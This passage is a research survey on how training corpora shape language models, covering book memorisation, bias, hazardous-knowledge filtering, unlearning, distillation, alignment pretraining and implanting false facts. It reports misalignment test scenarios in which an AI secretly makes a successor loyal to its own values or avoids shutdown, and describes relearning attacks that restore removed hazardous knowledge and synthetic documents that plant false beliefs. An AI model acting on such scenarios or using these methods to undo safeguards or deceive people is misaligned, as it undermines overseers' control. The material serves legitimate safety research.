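They repeated the calculation every 10 characters through the end of the book. Because they had the weights, they could compute each p directly instead of sampling thousands of continuations.

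A passage counted as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. To reach this threshold, a model must give the 50 tokens an average probability of about 87%, which is very unusual for original prose that it hasn't memorised. Even a probability of 90% for every token gives a product of only about 0.5%. By the pass@k formula, a passage at the threshold has a 63% chance of being reproduced at least once in 1,000 samples.

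To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one of these novels, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations was at least a trillion times less probable than the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it had memorised from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible. So lucky guesses rarely produce false positives, but the method can't always identify the source of a passage that appears in many places.

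Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows how much of two novels lies within passages that a model reproduces with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
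| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the corpus doesn't determine whether a model memorises it. Averages over the whole corpus also hide exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages picked at random from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given a few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a near-exact copy of the book.

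Popular books may stand out because the web contains many copies of their most quoted passages. Training choices also affect how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, though it isn't known whether the other two were trained on the whole book. All the Llama models were trained on Books3, and newer ones had usually memorised more than older ones of similar size. Developers can influence which text a model memorises, within the limit set by its storage capacity, for example by removing duplicates before training.

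The result also depends on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% when given 800. Someone who tested the model only with short prompts would have concluded that most of the novel was missing. A failed attempt to extract a passage is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't contain it.

Cooper and colleagues studied models that continue a text, not chatbots. Other researchers have extracted training text from commercial systems, so post-trained models can retain such passages too. These extractions don't show whether training designed to remove the passages would succeed, and testing that requires an experiment on the weights.

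### Biases after an exchange of fine-tuning data

Unlike verbatim text, a bias doesn't carry evidence of its origin. A model that prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to the same treatment with a "10% mortality rate" could have picked up that preference from the pretraining corpus or from fine-tuning examples. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the two sources by swapping the fine-tuning data of two base models. This requires fine-tuning but no new pretraining.

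The researchers measured 32 biases by comparing answers to pairs of prompts. To test anchoring, they asked the model in a neutral prompt what percentage of a budget to allocate to some purpose. In the other prompt, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. If the model's answers were higher on average with the second prompt, it was biased towards 74. They scaled the difference to a score between −1 and 1, where 0 means no systematic bias.

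The two base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of dialogues, and T5 on Flan, which contains single questions and answers from more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on both datasets, using three random seeds per combination, for a total of twelve models. If the biases come from the fine-tuning data, OLMo trained on Flan should have similar biases to T5 trained on Flan. If they come from the base model, OLMo trained on Flan should be more similar to OLMo trained on Tulu-2.

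The repeats were necessary because, with the same base model and data, some biases were close to zero with one random seed and much stronger with another. Even after averaging over the seeds, the bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original fine-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. They then grouped the models by base model or by fine-tuning data and calculated a silhouette score:

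silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping groups. The average score was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by base model, 0.028 when they grouped them by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 when they assigned the groups at random.

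The base model therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. A finer comparison used separate scores for 200 scenarios per bias. In that comparison, the fine-tuning data also had a statistically significant effect, with a score of 0.034 against 0.066 for the base model.

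Examining a single bias shows more clearly what each training stage contributed. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 before its original fine-tuning and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 still had positive ones. The base model largely determined the direction of these biases, but pretraining had not fixed the biases themselves, which barely appeared before fine-tuning.

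Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning, which might preserve more of the base model's influence than training all the weights would. They found the same pattern in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, though not under controlled conditions.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their pretraining corpora, so the exchange also can't show that the corpus caused the difference in bias. The researchers suggest that work on pretraining may reduce biases better than later training does, but their experiment doesn't compare the two, because neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was designed to remove the measured biases. A dataset that rewarded the same answer to both versions of each prompt would better test whether post-training can remove them.

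### What dated events reveal about a base model

Gaps in a model's knowledge are also traces of its training corpus. A model can't learn about an event from text written before it happened, so its knowledge of the news usually thins out towards a date known as the knowledge cutoff. To estimate this date from outside, a tester can write multiple-choice questions about events in each month, turn off web search, and find the month when the model's accuracy falls to the level of guessing, which is 12.5% with eight options per question.

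Developers often release several models from one pretraining run, and the models' knowledge cutoffs can hint at which releases share a base model. Suppose a company releases one model in March and another in July, and both answer questions well about events up to the previous December but only guess about later ones. A third model, released in September, also does well on questions about January and February. The simplest explanation is that the company built the first two on the same base model and pretrained a new one for the third.

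However, the company could have pretrained two separate models on the same text, which would give them the same cutoff but different weights. It could also have added news from January and February to an old base model during mid-training, which would make the third release look newer than it is. A small model trained on a larger model's answers may pick up some of the larger model's knowledge of recent events, even if its own pretraining corpus is older.

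The cutoff is often gradual, because people go on writing about an event for months or years. A corpus collected in December contains less about November than one collected later would, so accuracy may start to fall well before the last date in the corpus. Scores also vary by chance. With 50 questions per month, a model that only guesses will usually score between 4% and 22%, so a tester can easily place the cutoff a month or two too early or too late. Weak models are even harder to date, because they make many mistakes about every period.

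Matching cutoffs therefore suggest a shared base model, but confirming it requires the developer's records or a comparison of the weights, if they are public. An old cutoff doesn't show that the developer was unable to update the model, as the experiment with new documents and OLMo 2 makes clear. The model may lack recent knowledge only because nobody supplied the missing text.

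## Experiments that change the corpus before training

If a property comes from the corpus, a developer may be able to avoid it by changing the corpus. To test this, researchers train two models with the same architecture, size and amount of text, but add or remove one kind of document in one model's corpus. They then give both models the same further training and measure how much of the difference remains. The researchers deliberately changed only the documents in the experiments below, whereas the base models that Itzhak and colleagues compared also differed in design.

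The two largest studies used ordinary web text and models with nearly 7 billion weights, so they are closer to real development than the work with invented biographies. Both changed the mid-training text as well as the pretraining text, and most of their results show the combined effect of both changes.

### Removing a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on almost no text about hazardous biology would lack knowledge of the subject, and how much later training would be needed to add it. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

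The filter first flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model picked out of scientific papers on sensitive subjects. In a trial on labelled documents, this step caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A classifier can then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the corpus. Running both stages on all the text added less than 1% to the training computation.

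The strong filter used only the list and removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining documents the same way but added the classifier for mid-training, where it removed only 5.0%. The researchers replaced the removed text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to the hazards but fairly harmless. The standard set of questions was easy to game because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that presents each option to the model separately and counts the one it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer.

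| Corpus | Hazard-related questions, options shown | Hazard-related questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, they scored 9 or 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so filtering removed only about half of the advantage over guessing. The rest could come from general knowledge of biology, documents the filter missed, or remaining clues in the options. Filtering did not consistently reduce the models' general ability.

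The filtered models might also have done worse because the filter had removed practice questions along with the biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 more multiple-choice items, after removing any that the list of terms flagged. Both scores rose by about 2 points, and the gap between them went from 9.7 to 9.8 points. None of the models had been through instruction tuning, so this is the closest the study comes to giving both models the same post-training. The extra training did not narrow the gap, but the added items could not have supplied the missing facts.

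### Teaching the missing subject afterwards

A stronger test is to train the filtered models on the subject they missed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 24,453 papers about that subject, going through the collection twice, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The 10,000 steps are the length of the test and don't mark a point at which the protection failed. The filtered models may still have learned something from the papers, even though they withstood the training.

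This was a small amount of training in absolute terms. It took 34 processor-hours (17 hours on two processors), compared with about 15,600 for training one of the models from scratch. If the flagged documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the pretraining text, and the retraining supplied less than 1% as many. However, most of the removed tokens may have had nothing to do with the hazards.

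O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. For this kind of knowledge, they expect the main obstacle to reversing the developer's choice to be getting good training material, not computing. The test questions and the collection of papers together cost more than $200,000 to make.

The result was clearer after fine-tuning on unrelated text (Wikipedia articles), which did not improve the filtered models' performance on the hazard-related questions. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The circuit-broken models had therefore kept their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models had much less to recover.

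However, a model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the abstract. Filtering therefore protects less well when a model can search the web, at least for information that is easy to find there.

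The researchers also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones, by adding rewritten papers full of errors to the mid-training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazard-related questions. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

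Filtering depends on finding the right documents, and a filter that catches nearly all of them also removes many that are useful. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, kept the documents in the corpus but controlled which weights could learn from them. They reserved some of the neurons and attention heads in each layer for the unwanted subject. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that draw on earlier positions in the text.) Training then depends on how a classifier has labelled each document:

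- Documents on the unwanted subject can change only the reserved weights. The program calculates an update for the whole network, then sets it to zero everywhere else.
- For documents that are clearly on other subjects, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to predict this text without them.
- Documents without a confident label change all the weights in the usual way.

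When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should delete the subject and leave the rest of the model working.

This helps with labelling mistakes because training on documents that the classifier missed still mostly changes the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues showed this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove and leaving some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With filtering, the model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a small share of missed stories, though its English was somewhat better. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but all of these models are tiny.

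The researchers then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. As intended, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text, at any given level of performance on other subjects. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The researchers' method needed about 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same performance on general text.

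Shilov and colleagues tested how well the removal lasted by retraining each model on biology until its loss on biology text matched that of a model trained on all the data.

| How the researchers removed biology | Tokens of biology needed to restore the loss |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
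| Deleting reserved weights | 92 million |

The effect of deleting the weights lasted as long as that of the strict filter, and both lasted about seven times as long as the effect of the unlearning method. But all four models recovered, so none of these choices made the lack of biology permanent. The figures can't be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, because their models were 27 times as large, their subject was narrower, and they scored answers to questions instead of measuring the loss.

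Confinement can also damage the rest of a model. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine repeated passages to certain neurons. The model did worse than an ordinary one even with those neurons still in place, apparently because some neurons need to learn from all the text. Shilov and colleagues let unlabelled documents change every weight, which may have reduced this problem in their models.

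It may be possible to confine knowledge after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a procedure for models that, like MiMo-V2.6, route each token to a few of many experts. The developer freezes the layers that all tokens share and trains only the experts and routers. Training on hazardous text can change only a few chosen experts, and general text is never routed to them. The method relies on the other experts gradually losing their hazardous knowledge, because they now train only on general text. If they lose it, the developer can remove the knowledge from the model by deleting the chosen experts, without having planned for this during pretraining.

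### From knowledge to dispositions

Removing bad examples from a corpus may not remove bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models built by another team, each with 1.7 billion weights, one of which was trained on a corpus with toxic and harmful text filtered out. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning on harmful answers only slightly better than the other, and a few harmful examples in the prompt were more likely to make it behave badly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a small part of the corpus, but not for dispositions such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which don't depend on any particular fact.

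Developers can also leave such text in and change what the model learns from it. Korbak and colleagues proposed this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). In one version, called conditional training, a program scores each passage of the corpus and puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learns to write both kinds of text, and users ask for the good kind by starting the prompt with the "good" marker.

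Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), compares models trained this way throughout with models that saw the markers only near the end of training. On prompts designed to provoke bad answers, using the markers throughout always worked better than using them for only the last 330 million tokens, and usually better than using them for only the last 1.6 billion. The comparison does not test whether the effect would survive later training with a different aim.

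### Stories about good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it more likely to behave badly itself. Their baseline was O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, with a new round of mid-training. For one comparison model, they removed most of the text about AI from the corpus, which took out about 9% of the documents. For two others, they kept the full corpus and added artificial documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. They followed pretraining with ordinary post-training.

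The test consists of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the system's own values. The misalignment rate is how often the model chooses the bad option. For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faces a similar situation and chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. They generated none for the other 1,503 scenarios, which they based on a textbook.

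All the models then went through the same post-training, which followed the recipe for Olmo 3 but left out reinforcement learning. It consisted of 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs. The table gives misalignment rates on the scenarios from articles and podcasts. The last column compares each model's distance from the unfiltered model before and after post-training:

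share removed = 1 − (difference after / difference before)

| Text about AI in the corpus | Before post-training | After, no role given | After, told it is an AI assistant | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | – |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 70% or 30% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 39% or 19% |
| Good AI added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% | 55% or 39% |
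| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | Reversed |
| Bad AI added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 63% or 77% |

"At the end" means the researchers added the documents only in an extra billion tokens of training after mid-training. Half of those tokens were artificial. The last column has two values because the result depends on the prompt. Before post-training, the researchers told the model in every question that it was an AI, so the prompt that describes it as an AI assistant is the closer match to those questions.

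By that comparison, post-training removed about a fifth of the benefit of adding good examples throughout. On the textbook scenarios, post-training raised that model's rate from 5.9% to 9.6% and lowered the unfiltered model's from 39.6% to 38.8%, so it removed only 13% of the benefit. The effect therefore extends beyond the situations in the added documents, though perhaps not far. When Tice and colleagues added stories with kind and reliable AI characters during mid-training, the models improved much less, and post-training removed most of the differences they found in personality traits.

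A model that guesses would have a misalignment rate of 50%, and the unfiltered base model's rate was close to that. The base model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. The researchers presented each question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. Part of the base model's high rate may therefore reflect confusion about the questions instead of a bad disposition. The same may be true of the 50.8% rate for the model that saw bad examples throughout. Guessing can't explain the 73.5% rate for the model that saw them at the end, so that result is better evidence that such text makes a model choose badly.

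After post-training, the model trained throughout on text about bad AI chose the bad option less often than the unfiltered model, a reversal that is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. However, this model's misalignment rate had already fallen sharply at the start of mid-training, while it was still being trained on the bad examples, and they have no clear explanation for that. Because each model cost about $35,000 to train, they trained only one of each kind, so chance differences between runs may have contributed.

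Adding the good examples somewhat reduced ability. Averaged over seven tests after post-training, the unfiltered model scored 49%, the model with good examples throughout 45%, and the model with good examples at the end 47%. The size of the drop varied between tests. On a test of physical common sense, adding good examples throughout lowered the score from 66% to 55%. Adding bad examples throughout lowered it to 54%, so the good behaviour in the documents probably didn't cause the drop. The cause could have been the artificial text in general, the changed order of the data, or chance.

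### Would another recipe remove the difference?

The safety examples in this post-training mostly taught the models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, while the test scenarios are about deception, power and avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch is why the rate rose from 9.2% to 13.2% in the model with good examples throughout. The mismatch also makes the comparison between stages unequal, because that model had been trained on about 5.5 billion tokens aimed at the test, while the post-training that left the difference in place included little or nothing aimed at it.

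A model can reach a low rate without this kind of pretraining. The released 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, which had no such documents added, scored 15.2% with no role given, close to the 13.2% of the model with good examples throughout. Olmo 3 also had far more pretraining and a different corpus, so its post-training may not explain its low rate. A direct test would give the unfiltered model and the model with good examples the same post-training on scenarios about deception and shutdown, and increase the amount until the gap between their rates closed or stopped shrinking.

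The models with documents added at the end come close to such a test. Adding about 500 million tokens of good examples after the unfiltered model had finished mid-training cut its misalignment rate from 44.7% to 0.9%. On these questions, a short, targeted stage of next-token training could override whatever disposition the unfiltered corpus had produced. After post-training, this model was only 2 points worse than the one that had read good examples throughout. Korbak's results favour starting early more strongly, but they come from prompts written to provoke bad answers, unlike Tice and colleagues' scenarios.

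Tice and colleagues also continued training the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. Training on such neutral material tests Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity. The misalignment rates stayed about the same, which is evidence against a strong general tendency to return to the pretrained behaviour. However, the material came from collections used in mid-training and post-training, so it may have helped to preserve the post-trained behaviour.

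The effect was very different when the researchers used a low-rank method to fine-tune four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, including the one whose corpus had good examples throughout. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can have this effect. None of the four corpora consistently gave better protection than the others.

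## Experiments that remove or insert knowledge and traits after training

Changing the corpus means pretraining a model again. A developer who finds unwanted knowledge in a finished model will therefore usually try to remove it from the existing weights first, which researchers call unlearning. Most methods work in one of three ways:

- Some raise the loss on the unwanted text. Gradient difference, for example, trains the model to minimise −(loss on unwanted text) + α × (loss on text to keep). The first term makes the unwanted text less probable, and the second protects everything else, with α setting the balance.
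- Others disrupt the internal activity that the unwanted text evokes. A method called RMU pushes the activity in chosen layers towards a random direction whenever the model processes such text, and keeps the activity close to the original for other text.
- A third group looks for the weights that matter most to a particular fact and edits only those. Researchers use the same technique to insert facts.

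Any of these methods can make a model fail questions it used to answer correctly. The failure alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped using it.

### Retraining on some facts to find others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) counts a fact as removed only if the mutual information between the weights and the fact is zero. For example, if an unlearning method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been if the training text had said 1949.

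Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and divided them into five equal parts. They applied an unlearning method to all five, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. The four parts give no information about the fifth, so if the model recalls facts from the fifth, it must have kept them through the unlearning.

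They checked this reasoning with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the fifth part after retraining on the other four, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

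For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Even allowing for this, most of the knowledge had survived unlearning. Retraining still brought back much of the unwanted knowledge when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy to 25% on the knowledge it was meant to keep.

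The result was different for the random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but recovery rates for the other two methods were below 35%, which may be little better than guessing. Facts from fine-tuning may therefore be easier to erase than facts from pretraining, although this comparison relies on one artificial dataset. This difference also means that a method can look reliable when tested on newly taught facts and then fail on the knowledge developers most want to remove.

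A high recovery rate proves that information survived, but information can also survive when the rate is low. If a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some birthdays while giving others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test therefore detected the hidden information in this case, but it doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on some programming problems teaches a model to solve others.

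### Attempts at more durable unlearning

Two years later, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still calls the lack of robustness a critical problem, and notes that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives an example from a model with 7 billion weights. After a standard method removed knowledge of hazardous biology, the model answered 26% of the test questions correctly, about the same as guessing. After three passes of training on examples of the removed material, it answered 51% correctly. The paper proposes a method that it claims prevents this recovery.

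Retraining on the removed material itself is a more ambiguous test than Deeb and Roger's, because the model may be learning the material afresh. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) addresses this by including a model that never had the material as a baseline. It measures the shortest prompt that makes each model reproduce the rest of a removed answer. After retraining on a tenth of the removed data, models recovered less if the unlearning updates had treated each weight matrix as a whole than if they had adjusted its entries separately. The best combination of methods stayed close to the baseline throughout. So unlearning has improved on some tests, but this doesn't show that it would still work after retraining on more data or for longer.

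Other robustness tests change the weights only slightly or not at all. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method withstands both prompts designed to draw out the removed knowledge and rounding of the weights, which can cancel the small changes from unlearning. *DUET* (2026) compares two ways of making a model withhold answers about Harry Potter. An instruction in the prompt lowered the model's score on those questions from 40.0 to 4.5, but a second instruction to ignore the first brought it back to 37.6. When the researchers trained the model to withhold the answers without an instruction, it scored 6.0, and the counter-instruction raised that only to 7.3. Training protected the behaviour against prompts, but these results don't show how much retraining it would survive.

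### Training a new network on the unlearned model's outputs

Unlearning may be weak because it trains a model only on what to output. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this by giving a model ideal outputs to imitate. They pretrained one network with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual network until its predictions in both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only network.

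The two networks now predicted Korean equally badly. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual network improved much faster. A third network, which they had trained from random weights to imitate the English-only one, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network did. The three networks behaved alike before the Korean training, so no test of their outputs then could have revealed the difference.

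This type of imitation is called distillation. The third network resisted relearning because it had never contained any Korean, and the outputs it imitated gave it almost nothing to learn the language from. The bilingual network already had weights suited to Korean, and it could match the outputs while keeping some of those weights.

In practice, developers have no perfectly filtered model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning methods to remove Korean from a model, then distilled that model into a network with random weights. The new network relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a network trained on filtered text. The same held when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. However, distillation also passes on the faults of the model it copies. In the arithmetic experiment,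 the unlearning method RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method, and the network distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

#### What it costs

Training a new network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. They set

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

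and then repaired the damaged network by distillation. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Greater damage made the removal more durable but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to α, while for arithmetic α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference.

At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. If the same share held for the larger Olmo 3 model, the method would take about 24,000 to 33,000 processor-days on top of the original 40,700. By that measure, knowledge from pretraining is close to fixed because removing it takes so much computation.

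The real saving may be even smaller, because Lee and colleagues count training steps, and each distillation step runs the model being imitated as well as training the new one. Under the usual assumption that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, this adds about a third to the compute per step, which would raise the range to between 80% and 107%. The method's clearer advantage is that it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. Developers also often distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they could apply unlearning first with little extra compute.

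The method did less well at removing hazardous knowledge from a released model, Gemma 2 2B. It slowed relearning in every comparison, but the model lost nearly 5% on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original corpus. A developer who knows before pretraining which subject might need removing can instead confine it to separate parts of the network, as Shilov and colleagues did. Anthropic published a study of a similar approach in July 2026.

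### Adding facts one at a time

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying the share that contained facts it didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar examples much more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it became more likely to give false answers. One explanation is that such examples train a model to answer even when it has no basis for an answer.

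Editing one fact in a model should also change its answers to related questions. If a developer edits a model so that a politician belongs to a different party, the model should also change its answers about who leads her party and how she is likely to vote. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined them with AlphaEdit, a recent method that edits located weights. One of their edits was meant to make a model treat 450°F instead of 350°F as the standard temperature for baking a cake. The edits often implanted one aspect of a false fact or one of its consequences, but the model didn't apply the fact consistently in related tasks. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method makes single-sentence edits, and the researchers had to break stories several paragraphs long into separate claims to use it.

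### Training on thousands of invented documents

Slocum and colleagues had more success with text that resembled a pretraining corpus. For each false fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and used low-rank fine-tuning to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through post-training. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

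They then tested how far the model behaved as though the fact were true:

- In practical tasks the fact mattered but the request didn't mention it. The model might have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate how much bakeries spend on maintenance.
- Under challenge, the model received a warning that its training had included something false and an instruction to reason from first principles. In other tests it had to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, or defend its answers over four turns against another model that pointed out contradictions.
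- Inside the model, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified the implanted claim.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues tried to make the unmodified model accept the false fact with a prompt, using the best of 20. The prompted model used the false fact in practical tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The model trained on documents usually kept to it and sometimes produced arguments for it. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of written reasoning made almost no difference. In one example, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

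The method worked less well the more a claim conflicted with what the model already knew. The last column of the table comes from a harder test on a smaller Llama model, in which researchers trained a probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Type of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Detected by the specialised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the end of the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
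| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Two of five |
| Plausible technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often failed | Yes |

The example about gravity failed because the model used the false law to solve physics problems but correctly identified the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. The implanted claim and the original knowledge were evidently both available, and the wording of the request determined which one the model used. The results for recent events are less impressive than they look, because the unmodified model often favoured the false version. Detection by a probe doesn't prove that a model treats a claim as false, because the probe may have relied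 partly on words of surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web text.

#### How much text it takes, and of what kind

The false facts usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions in a pretraining corpus. Less plausible facts needed more documents. When all 40,000 documents paraphrased one description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did with varied documents, but much worse on indirect consequences. Similarly, in the experiments on invented biographies, facts that appeared in only one wording were hard to retrieve. It made no clear difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, fictional ones or none.

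A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained a model on such documents so that it would accept whatever facts a marked part of the prompt contained. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model abandoned the facts under repeated objections more easily than models trained on one fact each.

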